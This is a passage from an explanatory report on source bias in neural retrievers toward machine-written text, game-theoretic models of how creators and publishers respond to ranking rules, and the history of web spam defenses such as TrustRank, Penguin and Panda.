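A retriever learns to score passages that people marked as relevant (positives) above other passages (negatives). Huang and colleagues found that positives tend to be more predictable and to use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a model that learns to treat these traits as signs of relevance will also favor rewrites.

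The mathematics of the usual training method shows how this happens. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best score for document d and query q is

s(q, d) = log [ P₊(d | q) / P₋(d | q) ] + C(q)

P₊ is the probability of drawing d as a positive for that query, P₋ is the probability of drawing it as a negative, and C(q) is the same for every document. Suppose that, among passages with the same meaning, 60% of positives are polished but only 40% of negatives are. Polish then raises a passage's score by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and lack of polish lowers it by the same amount. A rewrite that only adds polish therefore scores 0.81 higher than its original.

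The embeddings fit this account. Huang and colleagues subtracted each original's embedding from its rewrite's, which gives the d of the potter example. The average d pointed in a similar direction across datasets and retrievers. It also partly matched the direction of the average difference between positives and negatives, more than random lists of numbers would. But the two measured properties explain little on their own. Across 57.6 million query–document pairs, perplexity and score had a correlation between −0.02 and −0.03. Predictability is probably one part of a broader difference in style.

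A related study suggests that the problem extends beyond machine-written text. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) examined three newer retrievers and found that their embeddings favor certain documents regardless of the query. Self-contained summaries of mainstream topics were easier to find, while niche, fragmentary or highly technical texts were harder to find, even when relevant. Originators often publish these harder-to-find texts. For example, a lab's first report of a result may be technical and incomplete, while a news site's summary of it is the kind of text these retrievers favor.

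Huang and colleagues tested two remedies, one of which changes the negatives. When they drew negatives only from passages marked relevant to other queries, both sides of the comparison were equally polished, and the average ΔNDSR was −0.023. The standard method, which adds similar-looking passages from the whole collection, gave −0.097. The fairer model was slightly worse at search, scoring 0.475 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.493 for the standard method. Choosing harder negatives from the same polished pool raised the score to 0.478 and kept the bias at −0.023.

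The other remedy works on a finished model. It takes the average direction from human to machine text, scaled to length 1 and written n, and removes that component from every document's embedding v:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

The researchers estimated n from 1,100 pairs in other datasets, so the method did not need examples from the collection under test. The average bias fell to between 13% and 68% of its original size, depending on the model. The correction also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with rewrites by a different language model, Qwen3. Before using the correction, an engineer should check how much it lowers search quality, since n may also contain some information about relevance.

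### The training data can reverse the direction

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, had reached a similar conclusion about MS MARCO in February, but they found that other relevance labels can have the opposite effect. They trained four models on questions paired with human-written Wikipedia passages, and all four favored human text. The gap between the scores for human and LLM-generated text was 33% to 96% of their average. Training on scientific abstracts gave mixed results.

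This is hard to reconcile with another result from Huang and colleagues, who tested a public retriever trained only on the same family of Wikipedia questions. Its average ΔNDSR was −0.263, a stronger preference for machine text than any of their five main models had. The difference may come from the choice of negatives, or from Xion and Nejdl testing their models on the collection they had trained on, where the models may have learned the style of those passages. Neither study settles which explanation is right, so a designer can't infer the direction of a model's bias from its use of human labels.

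Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation. They attached a word-prediction layer to each retriever and checked whether the more predictable version of a passage also got the higher score. The two matched about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on the abstracts. This result is evidence against perplexity as the main cause, and it is compatible with the very small correlations that Huang and colleagues found. But the test is weaker than it looks, because the layer came from a different model and may measure predictability poorly once training has changed the retriever.

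Machine-written training data had a clearer effect. When Xion and Nejdl trained the same models on Llama 2's versions of the passages, most of them favored machine text. Contriever went from 96% in favor of human text to 50% in favor of machine text when only the authorship of the Wikipedia training passages changed.

This could create a feedback loop. If a system ranks rewrites higher, they get more clicks, and the next model trains on those clicks as signs of relevance. The examples marked relevant then include more machine text, so the new model ranks rewrites higher still. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias*, simulated such a loop in recommenders that predict a person's next choice from past ones. The models ranked AI-generated text higher from the start, and the preference grew as they trained on simulated clicks. Once such text dominated, the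 recommendations could also get worse. Unlike the simulated users, real readers might tire of machine text and break the loop.

### Running the test

These experiments tested public research models, almost always on text, and none measured a commercial feed. The main ones tested search in collections that were half machine-written. A feed also uses predicted reactions, account history and past engagement, which could outweigh a bias of this size or add to it. Xion and Nejdl cite studies that found a similar preference for AI-generated images and videos, but those also tested retrieval models. Finding out whether a particular company's feed favors rewrites therefore requires testing that feed's own models.

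For text, an engineer with access to the system could proceed as follows:

1. Pick about 1,000 originals from the platform and have at least two language models rewrite each one, without showing them any queries. Ask a few people to paraphrase some of the same texts.
2. Have raters who don't know the source check that each pair means the same thing, and drop the pairs that fail.
3. Put both versions in a test index with the same account, date and engagement history.
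4. Run real users' queries, or real user embeddings for a feed, through the similarity search and the heavier scoring model separately.
5. Calculate ΔNDSR for the top five results, and count how often the rewrite outranks its own original.

The human paraphrases help the engineer tell whether the model favors machine style or any tidy rewording. People should write the queries, because query style may affect the ranking. Dai and colleagues suggested that keyword methods favored human texts partly because people had also written the queries. The separate runs matter because the same study found more bias in re-rankers than in the first search. ΔNDSR doesn't account for relevance, so the engineer should also count wins within pairs. With 1,000 independent pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a 55–45 split. With 100 pairs, the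 margin is about 10 points, which is too large to detect that split.

The test should also control for length, because machine rewrites are often shorter than their originals and retrievers tend to favor short passages. Huang and colleagues repeated their test with rewrites that were 3% to 45% longer than the originals. The relevance-trained models still favored machine text in 64 of 70 combinations, but the average ΔNDSR shrank from about −0.10 to −0.05. A different language model wrote the longer versions, so length may not explain the whole change. The engineer should have the same model write shorter, equal-length and longer versions of each text, and report the results for each length separately.

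For video, the main thing to measure is how much of the original's audience a copy inherits. The engineer can place an unwatched copy in the test index, list the 10,000 users who score highest for it, and count how many are also in the original's top 10,000. Two independently made pottery videos also share viewers, so the engineer needs a baseline, which can be the original's overlap with a new video on the same subject by another creator. If the copy shares 8,000 users with the original and the other video shares 3,000, about 5,000 of the copy's likely viewers are due to copying rather than to the subject.

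Old logs can also show where the system placed the original on its first day, before it had any viewers. If the copy starts much closer to the eventual audience than the original did, the imitator is benefiting from the originator's trial. The platform needs to repeat both tests whenever it retrains its models, because new training data can change the size and even the direction of the bias.

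## Predicting how creators and publishers respond to a ranking rule

The audits described so far test a ranking system on content that already exists. Once a new rule is live, creators and publishers look at what ranks well and change what they make, so a rule that favors originators in tests may favor imitators a few months later. An ordinary A/B test is likely to miss this. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* that a platform can't easily split creators into separate test groups, and that creators often take time to adapt.

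Game theory can help predict how suppliers will respond to a ranking rule by treating each one as a player whose move is the item it publishes. A supplier's payoff, the exposure it gets minus any cost, depends on what the other suppliers publish. In an equilibrium, no supplier can gain by changing only its own content, so the equilibrium shows what content a rule rewards once everyone has adapted. Each supplier settles on one item in a pure equilibrium, while suppliers choose at random among several in a mixed one. Under some rules, no pure equilibrium exists, and suppliers keep revising their content.

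### Copying the leader when the rule is hidden

Most publishers can see rankings but not the function that produces them. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) showed why it makes sense for them to imitate the top-ranked document.

Suppose each text is represented by a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of its words that repeat the search query. The score rises up to a single peak and falls after it, but publishers don't know where the peak is. Three publishers submit texts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the one at 0.5 wins. If the peak were at 0.2 or lower, the text at 0.2 would have beaten the one at 0.5, so the peak must be higher than 0.2. By the same reasoning, it must be lower than 0.9. The publisher at 0.2 now knows that moving down can't help and that a text slightly above 0.2 might be the best one. If changing a text takes a little effort,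 it makes sense for this publisher to take a small step up, toward the winner. The publisher at 0.9 steps down for the same reason, and the winner keeps its text unchanged.

Raifer and colleagues proved that these moves form an equilibrium in which each publisher minimizes its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what a publisher earned and what it could have earned had it known the ranking function. The proof doesn't require the winning text to be good or the losers to understand why it won.

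The researchers then ran the competition with 52 students. Each of 31 search queries had its own eight-round contest, usually among five students. The students wrote texts of up to 150 words for extra exam credit, and after each round they saw one another's texts in ranked order. They knew nothing about the ranking function, which combined 25 features and was not single-peaked.

The students still behaved much as the theory predicts. Texts that won after losing at least four rounds in a row had moved toward earlier winners on features such as the share of query words, whether they started with higher or lower values than those winners. The researchers also trained a classifier to pick the next winner among the previous round's losers, using only how each text had changed and how similar it was to the last winner. It labeled 87.8% of texts correctly, compared with 75.3% for labeling every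 text a loser.

The contest ranked exact duplicates last but let students copy parts of other texts. This penalty did not prevent imitation, because students could avoid it by changing some words. The texts also became less relevant over the rounds, although imitation was not the only cause. From the second round, the ranking function favored texts that differed from the example all students had started with, and some students responded by adding irrelevant material.

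### How a herd forms

Imitation can also spread a mistake, as in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose a search engine favors either long pages or short ones, and each publisher has a private hint that is right two thirds of the time. The first two publishers choose long pages. The third sees their choices and has a hint that points to short pages, but two hints against one make long pages the better guess, so it ignores its own hint. Later publishers learn nothing new from its choice, so they also choose long pages, whatever their own hints. The first two hints are both wrong one time in nine, and then every publisher chooses wrong.

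Publishers in a ranking contest have more information, because they see which page won. But they don't see why, so they may copy features that had nothing to do with its success.

In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021) tested whether a search engine could start such a herd deliberately. Over two semesters, 100 students took part in 240 contests of five rounds each. In each contest, two students saw a ranking of five texts that included their own. Texts from the 2017 competition filled other places, and the students did not know that those rivals were artificial. In 150 of the contests, the researchers wrote a text and ranked it first in every round, whatever its score.

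| Text planted in first place | Contests | What the students then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 30 | Texts with slightly more query words and little change in relevance |
| A text on one sub-topic | 60 | Texts closer to that planted text than to one on another sub-topic |
| An irrelevant text containing the query words | 30 | Much less relevant texts |
| A short relevant text, about 30 words on average | 30 | Much shorter texts until the fourth round, then slightly longer ones |
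| A relevant text without the query words | 30 | Texts with fewer query words, with a partial recovery in the last round or two |

For the query "barbados", which stood for a request about the island's history, the irrelevant text described the pirate Stede Bonnet, and the text without query words called the island "Bimshire". The text without query words gave the most surprising result. The students were taking a course on search and knew that ranking functions reward query words, yet they removed those words and started putting them back only in the last rounds. Goren and colleagues suggest that by then the students had noticed the change wasn't helping. Feedback may therefore correct herding, but in a real market several rounds could mean months of worse content.

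In the other 60 contests, the researchers changed the ranking function to favor one sub-topic instead of planting a text. The students' texts moved toward that sub-topic too, and by one measure moved further than in the contests with a planted text. A small unannounced bias in a ranking system, such as some retrievers' tendency to rank machine-written text higher, could similarly influence what people write.

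These were short contests for course credit with no real searchers, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Even the direction is a problem for anyone who wants to favor originators. If a platform starts to favor short videos, suppliers see them at the top and make more. But if it starts to favor original videos, suppliers who see the potter's glazing video at the top may make glazing videos too, because nobody can tell from watching a video that it was the first of its kind. To prevent this, the platform would have to announce what it is rewarding, and suppliers would have to see copies of the top video fail.

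### Why ranking by relevance can narrow what people write about

Publishers can also crowd into the same topics when they know exactly how the ranking works. Most search methods follow the probability ranking principle, ordering documents by how likely each is to be relevant to the query. This is the best rule for a fixed collection, under standard assumptions. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) studied what happens when publishers choose their topics in response to it, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*.

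Take two equally good publishers, and suppose that 70% of searches are about glazing and 30% about kiln repair. Each publisher writes one page on one topic, and only the top result gets a visit. If both choose the same topic, each comes first half the time. The table shows the share of all searches that a publisher wins:

| | Rival writes about glazing | Rival writes about kiln repair |
|---|---|---|
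| Publisher writes about glazing | 35% | 70% |
| Publisher writes about kiln repair | 30% | 15% |

Each publisher does better by writing about glazing, whatever the other does, so both choose it and the 30% of searchers who want the other topic find nothing. If the publishers had split the topics, everyone would have found a page. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that when there are two topics and each page covers only one, the search engine can't fix this by changing how it ranks pages.

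The search engine can do better if a page may cover both topics. Suppose a combined page is 90% as useful as a dedicated one. Under the relevance rule, a dedicated glazing page ranks above it for glazing searches, so a combined page ranks first only for kiln searches and gets 0.9 × 30%, or 27%. That is less than the 35% each publisher gets when both write glazing pages, so nobody writes a combined page. Suppose the search engine instead puts the combined page first for about 32% of glazing searches. If one publisher writes a glazing page and the other a combined page, each gets about 47%, and neither gains by switching. Total usefulness to searchers rises from 70% of the maximum to about 95%, because kiln searchers now get an answer and the page some glazing searchers get is only slightly worse. This rule also has a mixed equilibrium, in which total usefulness is about 91% of the maximum.

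Differences in quality can also leave a topic uncovered. Suppose glazing and kilns are equally popular topics, and a large publisher can write either a glazing page of quality 1 or a kiln page of quality 0.95. A potter can write only about glazing, at quality 0.9. If pages are ranked by quality, the large publisher chooses glazing, the potter gets no visits, and nobody covers kilns. In the worst cases, ranking by quality loses almost half of the possible total quality. Ben Basat and colleagues proposed flipping a coin for first place whenever the weaker page is at least about 68% as good as the stronger one. The large publisher could then expect only 0.5 from glazing, so it would move to kilns and leave glazing to the potter. With two publishers, this rule limits the loss to about 41%.

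The coin flip would be risky on a platform full of imitators, because the model doesn't distinguish a potter with her own method from someone who paraphrased the leading page. A paraphrase 70% as good as its source would get half of the top places. A designer would have to remove copies before randomizing among near-equals.

### When creators specialize and when they converge

Recommenders differ from this search example because viewers want different things. A creator can try to please everyone a little or one group a lot. Even so, making what viewers like best does not always win the most views. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, give an example with three users, each of whom sees the available item they like most. The numbers are satisfaction levels from 0 to 1:

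| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First creator's option A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First creator's option B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Rival's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With option B, the first creator wins only user 3, and total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. With option A, the creator wins users 2 and 3, but total satisfaction falls to 2.0. The creator picks A because it only has to beat the rival by a little to win user 2, and user 3 has nothing better to watch.

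Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also proved that no recommender can always show something, meet their fairness conditions and guarantee a pure equilibrium all at once. Their proof uses items that beat one another in a circle, as in rock paper scissors, so one of the two creators always wants to switch. One fairness condition requires that two items that satisfy a user equally have the same chance of appearing, so an excellent copy of the potter's video would have to be shown as often as the original. A designer who wants to favor originators has to reject that condition, or at least apply it only after deciding whose work each item is.

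Hron and colleagues used the kind of embeddings that real recommenders use. Each creator chooses a direction for its item, and all items have length 1. A viewer with embedding c sees item i with probability

pᵢ(c) = exp(c · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(c · sⱼ / τ)

Here sᵢ is the item's embedding, c · sᵢ is the dot product, and the sum runs over all items. The temperature τ controls how widely exposure spreads. When τ is near zero, the best match gets almost every view. A high τ gives other items a substantial share, as happens when a platform explores by showing people items other than the best match.

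Suppose half of viewers are at (1, 0), crafts, and half at (0, 1), comedy. Three creators all make an equal mix of the two, at (0.71, 0.71), so each gets a third of the views. If one switches to pure crafts, that creator's share rises to about 45% when τ is 0.1 (low exploration) but falls to about 30% when τ is 1 (high exploration), so with high exploration all three stay in the middle. Hron and colleagues proved that, for a high enough τ, everyone aiming at the average viewer is an equilibrium or very close to one. Adding randomness to a feed to help unusual work could therefore lead creators to make blander work.

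*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) also lets creators choose the quality of their items. Each item is a vector whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality, and every viewer sees the item that matches them best. An item of length L, measured as ordinary geometric length, costs L to the power β to produce. If there are two groups of viewers with completely different tastes, creators can all converge on one genre when β is 2 or less, but must specialize when β is greater than 2.

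A creator does better serving one group when an item for both would cost more than twice as much, because the shared item reaches only twice as many people. An item that offers quality q to one group has length q and costs q to the power β. An item that offers q to both groups must be long enough in two directions, so it has length 1.41q and costs 2 to the power β/2 times as much. At β = 1 it costs 1.41 times as much, so serving both groups is better. At β = 2 it costs exactly twice as much, and at β = 4 it costs four times as much, so serving one group is better. If the two groups have similar tastes, a shared item needs less extra length, so β must be higher before serving one group is better.

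This condition depends on how much the groups differ and how quickly costs rise with quality, not on the number of creators. If AI tools make it easier to be good at everything at once, which amounts to a lower β, more competition won't by itself bring variety back. Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that creators make zero profit when they converge on one genre, while specialists can profit because they face less competition.

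In these models, creators converge when they make the same kind of thing, which is different from copying. Ten potters, for example, can each film their own glazing method. But when a genre yields no profit, originators cannot cover the cost of their failed attempts, so they would be the first to lose money.

### Suppliers that use language models

*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) cites earlier contests in which language-model agents edited documents to improve their rank, competing against people in some and against one another in others. In both, the less successful competitors tended to copy the leaders. In Raifer's theory, the loser makes only a small change in each round, but an agent can make many such changes in a day.

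Nachimovsky and colleagues found in experiments that an agent was better at raising a document's rank when the same language model did both the writing and the ranking. A supplier who can work out which model a platform uses therefore has a reason to write with it. If many suppliers do so, their texts may become similar in style even if none copies another.

In real search, people phrase the same need in many ways, so publishers compete for several queries at once. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) showed that in this setting, publishers who keep making their best available change may never settle into an equilibrium, even if one exists. The search engine might have to intervene for them to reach it.

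AI also changes who can afford to compete. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, modeled people and generative AI as rivals in a generalized Tullock contest. In the simplest version of such a contest, suppliers share a prize in proportion to their effort:

share of i = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Yao and colleagues found that human and AI content can coexist in a stable equilibrium. The simple version shows how this can happen and how fragile it may be. Suppose the prize is 1, and a unit of effort costs a person 1 and an AI supplier 0.1. In equilibrium, the person puts in about 0.08 units and the AI supplier about 0.83. The person gets 9% of the prize and keeps less than 1% after costs. If a second AI supplier with the same costs enters, the two AI suppliers put in 2.5 units each, and the person drops out because their first bit of effort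 would bring in only 0.2 per unit while costing 1.

*Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) gives the general condition for entry when suppliers share a reward in proportion to quality. A supplier takes part only if its first unit of quality costs less than 1 divided by the total quality of its active rivals. Entry therefore depends on how cheaply a supplier can make poor content, and being efficient at excellent work doesn't help. Imitators would do well, because copying makes the first units of quality almost free. The paper also points out that if the total reward is fixed and the number of suppliers grows without limit, each can spend less and less, so average quality falls toward zero. A revenue pool that a platform divides by views resembles this contest.

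*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) reaches a less optimistic conclusion than Yao and colleagues. In its model, which also follows competition over time, humans eventually stop creating on every topic as AI becomes competitive. Creators can at best delay that moment and earn as much as possible before then. The paper also notes that AI depends on human material, so without new human work, AI output could get worse and demand for human creators could return. Neither model shows which outcome is more likely on a real platform, which depends on how quickly AI catches up on a topic and how often new topics appear.

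### Competing to be cited in AI answers

A growing number of people read an AI-written answer instead of a list of links, and publishers get exposure when the answer cites them. In July 2026, Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, modeled publishers who compete for these citations. Each publisher starts with a text it would like to publish and pays a cost for departing from it:

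uᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · d(xᵢ, xᵢ⁰)

Here rᵢ is the publisher's share of the citations, d is the distance between its current text xᵢ and its original text xᵢ⁰, and λᵢ is how much the publisher dislikes moving away from its original text. The platform writes an answer by averaging some of the published texts and mixing in information from its own model. It then credits each text according to how close it is to the answer.

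If the closest text gets all the credit, there may be no pure equilibrium. Suppose two publishers start equally far from an answer, the citation is worth 1, and revising a text to match the answer exactly would lower its publisher's payoff by 0.6. If both match it, each gets 0.5 for the citation and loses 0.1 overall, so one returns to its original text. The other now needs to be only slightly closer than its rival, so it moves most of the way back too. The first publisher can then overtake it with a small revision, and the cycle repeats. The answer stays fixed in this example, but in the full model it also shifts whenever the texts behind it change.

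Dekel and colleagues simulated five publishers, running each setup 500 times for up to 1,000 rounds. The publishers almost never settled under the winner-takes-all rule. When the answer drew on every publisher's text, they settled under a softmax rule, which gives closer texts larger shares but still gives the others some. Under the same condition, a linear rule, whose shares change in proportion to distance, guarantees that publishers settle. Neither rule guarantees stability when the answer uses only a few retrieved documents, as AI search on the open web normally does.

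The two gentler rules were more stable than winner-takes-all, but in most settings they gave users less relevant answers and citations. When answers came entirely from publishers' texts, however, winner-takes-all gave less relevant answers. Publishers were also much worse off under winner-takes-all, because they moved further from what they had originally wanted to say. The best rule therefore depends on how much weight the platform gives to publishers.

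None of the three rules depends on where the information came from. A content farm's paraphrase of a lab's technical report could therefore be closer to the answer than the report itself and get more of the credit. The farm could make its paraphrase closer by running it through the same language model that writes the answers.

### Where the models depart from real platforms

These models leave out who made something first, which is their most serious gap for this purpose. A supplier's production cost depends only on the kind of item it makes, whether it developed the idea or took it from someone else. Real imitators spend less and avoid most of the failures, so the models probably understate how much copying a rule will attract. A designer can partly correct for this by giving some suppliers a much lower cost for items that resemble an existing hit.

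The models also differ in what suppliers know. The publishers in Raifer's model know almost nothing about the ranking function, while those of Ben Basat and colleagues know the rule and how often people search for each topic. Real suppliers are somewhere in between. Anyone can read the weight that X gives to a reply, but X's prediction of whether a post will get replies depends on data outsiders don't have. Publishing the weights may therefore change which posts people imitate without ending imitation.

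Suppliers also have less control in practice. Hron and colleagues let creators place an item anywhere among the embeddings, and say this is probably their least realistic assumption. A creator can change footage or a title but often doesn't know how the change will move the embedding. Creators can partly make up for this through trial and error, which is easiest for operators who upload hundreds of versions. Most of the models leave out these operators because they give each supplier a single item and keep the number of suppliers fixed.

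Creators' and publishers' motives also vary. Ben Basat and colleagues assume that a publisher earns more when its page is more useful to the reader. That assumption is false for an account that copies dance videos with superficial changes to send people to a subscription page. Many hobbyists would post the same videos whatever they earned under the ranking rule.

An equilibrium takes time to reach, and platforms rarely keep the same rules for long. X changed its weights between August and December 2026, possibly before many suppliers had adapted to the old ones. A model therefore predicts which way suppliers will move more reliably than where they will end up. For a proposed rule, a designer can list the easiest changes that would raise a supplier's score and check which of them an imitator could make without producing anything new. Language-model agents can then act as suppliers in a simulated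 contest, which may reveal changes the designer missed.

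## What web search learned from link farms and copied pages

Web search has the longest record of suppliers adapting to a ranking rule. Early search engines matched the words on a page to the words in a query, so suppliers stuffed their pages with popular words. In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, added links from other people's pages as evidence, which suppliers could not simply type into their own pages. Within a few years, suppliers were also manufacturing links.

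### PageRank and the link farm

Page and Brin's method, PageRank, gives a page a high score if pages with high scores link to it. The score of page i is

p(i) = c · Σ p(j) / out(j) + (1 − c) / N

The sum runs over the pages j that link to i, out(j) is the number of links on page j, and N is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor c, usually 0.85, is the probability that a reader clicks a random link on the current page instead of jumping to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is roughly the share of time this reader spends on it, so the average page scores 1/N. The scores below are multiples of that average. A page nobody links to still scores 0.15 because of the random jumps.

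A link farm is a group of pages built to collect these small free scores and pass them to one target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out which arrangement raises the target most. Each of k boosting pages links only to the target, and the target links only to the boosting pages. With t for the target's score and b for the score of each boosting page, the PageRank formula gives

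b = c · t / k + (1 − c) / N

t = c · k · b + (1 − c) / N

Putting the first equation into the second gives t(1 − c²) = (1 − c)(1 + ck) / N, and dividing by 1 − c² leaves

t = (1 + ck) / ((1 + c) N)

With 1,000 boosting pages and a damping factor of c = 0.85, the target's PageRank is 851 / 1.85, or about 460, times that of the average page. If the target linked to an outside page instead of back to the farm, it would score only about 128 times the average. To reach 460 honestly, a page would need links from about 5,400 average pages that each have ten links. The spammer needs only 1,000 pages, even if nobody reads them, and each additional page raises the target's score by about 0.46 times the average.

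Links from outside the farm also raise the target's score. Suppose a spammer posts a comment on a message board page that scores 100 and has 20 links. The comment raises the target's score by about 15, as much as 33 more boosting pages would.

Two spammers can both gain by cooperating. If each has 1,000 boosting pages, they can link their targets to each other and delete the targets' links back to the boosting pages. Each target's score then rises from 460 to 851. The total score of all 2,002 pages stays the same, but the boosting pages drop from 0.54 to 0.15 each and the targets get the difference. Larger alliances can be less stable. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give an example of ten farms, with 1,000 to 10,000 boosting pages each, whose targets link in a ring. The largest farm contributes more score than it receives, so it would do better alone. If every target instead links to every other,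 all ten farms gain.

### Starting from trusted pages

Link farms work because every page gets the free 0.15, whoever made it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed giving a free score only to sites that a person had checked. They assumed that good pages seldom link to bad ones, since their authors have little reason to. The method has four steps:

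1. Reverse every link on the web and compute PageRank on the result. A high score now means that a reader starting at the site could reach many others, so the site would make a useful starting point.
2. Have an expert inspect the highest-scoring sites and keep the good ones as seeds.
3. Divide a total of 1 equally among the seeds and give every other site 0. Call these starting scores d.
4. Compute trust scores by repeating t(i) = 0.85 · Σ t(j) / out(j) + 0.15 · d(i) until the order of the sites settles, which took about 20 rounds.

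Suppose a potters' guild is the only seed. No site links to it, and it links to two sites, the potter's and a museum's. The guild scores 0.15, and the potter's site gets 0.85 × 0.15 / 2, or about 0.064. The 1,000-page link farm gets nothing, because no path of links leads from the guild to it.

If the spammer gets a link on the potter's site, trust flows into the farm. The target and its boosting pages can still multiply that trust by passing it back and forth, but the multiplier is the same with one boosting page as with a thousand. Building more pages no longer helps, so the spammer has to get links from trusted sites instead.

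Gyöngyi and colleagues tested this on the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. Many of the 25,000 best candidates for seed sites were spam, partly because spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a volunteer-edited catalog of the web. The researchers dropped sites that no major directory listed, which left 7,900. They inspected 1,250 of these and kept 178 as seeds, each with a clearly identifiable owner, such as a university, a government body or a company.

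"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" compares ranking sites by PageRank with ranking them by trust. The researchers first sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score, so the top bucket had 86 sites and the bottom one about 5 million. They inspected 50 sites from each bucket and could classify 748 of the 1,000, of which 135 were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the classified sites in the second-highest bucket and 50% of those in the ninth and tenth. When sites were ranked by trust instead, the top five buckets contained virtually no spam.

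TrustRank did much less for good sites further down. Only 55% of the good sites in the sample reached the top ten trust buckets. More than 13 million sites had no links from other sites, and all of these except seeds scored zero. A potter's new website would also score zero, the same as a new spam site. The evidence also depends on one person's judgment, because Gyöngyi classified the sample alone.

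A later method, spam mass, estimates how much of a page's PageRank comes from sources that nobody has vetted:

mass(i) = (p(i) − p̃(i)) / p(i)

Here p̃ is the PageRank that remains when the random jumps lead only to known good pages. If a farm's target scores 475 and known good sites account for 15 of that, its spam mass is 460 / 475, or 0.97. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that about 95% of the 25,000 sites they flagged this way were targets of very large link farms. That figure doesn't show how many farms the method missed. An honest page that can't be reached by links from any known good site would also have a spam mass of 1, so the measure is useful mainly for pages with a suspiciously high PageRank.

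Other researchers looked for link patterns typical of farms. Spammers often generated farms by machine, so an unusual number of pages had exactly the same number of links. Skilled spammers avoided detection by building irregular farms. Another method flagged groups of pages that amplified one another's scores, but it also flagged bloggers who often linked to each other.

Spammers had several ways to get links from trusted sites. They posted comments on unmoderated message boards. They also built honey pots, pages that attracted links with useful content, such as copies of Unix manuals, and contained hidden links to spam. Google's current spam policies list many more methods, including paying for links, sending people products in exchange for links, and hiding links in widgets that other sites embed. Some spammers buy expired domains, which can still have links earned by the previous owner.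 Google's examples include casino content on a former elementary school's site.

### Ignoring a bad signal or punishing it

A search engine that finds a bought link can ignore the link or demote the site it points to. Google has tried both. In 2005 it introduced a "nofollow" tag, which lets a site publish a link without vouching for it. Google still permits paid links that carry this tag or a newer one, "sponsored".

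In April 2012 Google released Penguin, an update that demoted sites for manipulative links and affected about 3% of English-language searches. Because anyone can link to any site, site owners worried that rivals would buy bad links to their pages. That October Google released a tool for disowning links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to discount bad links instead of demoting whole sites. By December 2022 it had fully deployed SpamBrain, its AI spam detector, against link spam, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on search marketing.

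Punishing sites for bought links deters buyers more than ignoring the links does, but it also lets people harm their rivals' sites. Suppose a bought link costs $50, brings in $500 if it counts, and has an 80% chance of detection. If the search engine only ignores the links it detects, the buyer makes an average of $50 (0.2 × 500 − 50) and keeps buying. If detection also costs the site $1,000, the buyer loses an average of $750. But a rival could then spend $50 on a link to someone else's site and cost that site's owner an average of $700.

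For a recommender, this suggests ignoring suspicious signals that outsiders can create and penalizing uploaders only for what they control. Uploaders choose what they post, so a penalty for repeated re-uploads is fairly safe. Anyone can buy fake likes for a competitor's video, so the platform should ignore those likes and penalize the uploader only if it can show that the uploader bought them.

### Scrapers and content farms

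Links only partly protected originators from copying. In late 2010, programmers complained that copies of answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, ranked above the originals on Google. The copies were often legal, because Stack Overflow's license let anyone republish the answers with credit. Jeff Atwood, one of its founders, wrote in January 2011 that the site depended on Google for about 88% of its traffic.

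Search engines could group near-identical pages by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text, but a match doesn't show which page came first. Google later announced a change meant to rank the site that wrote something above sites that copied it. The change affected slightly more than 2% of searches.

Content farms such as Demand Media posed a different problem, because most of their cheap freelance articles were not copies. In February 2011 Google responded with Panda, which noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. Google had asked people to rate sites by answering questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card. Its engineers then built a classifier to reproduce those judgments from features software could measure.

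Panda could lower the ranking of a whole site, so adding weak pages could lose the owner money. Suppose a site has 1,000 pages that each earn $20, and its owner can add 1,000 weak ones that each earn $1 more than they cost. If the search engine ranks each page separately, the owner gains $1,000. If the new pages lower the whole site's ranking and the old pages lose 10% of their income, the owner loses $2,000 on the old pages and ends up $1,000 worse off. A recommender could similarly make an account's failed uploads count against its later ones. That would weaken the upload lottery, but it would also punish originators who experiment.

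The obvious way around such a rule is to spread the weak pages over many sites. Google now treats it as abuse to create several sites to hide the scale of such content. Site-level judgments can also hurt originators directly. After Panda, some owners of demoted sites complained that copies of their articles on other sites ranked above the originals.

In May 2011 Google published a list of questions for site owners, including whether an article provided original reporting, research or analysis. A rater can see some evidence of originality on the page, such as photographs of a test, but can't tell from the page whether someone else did the test.

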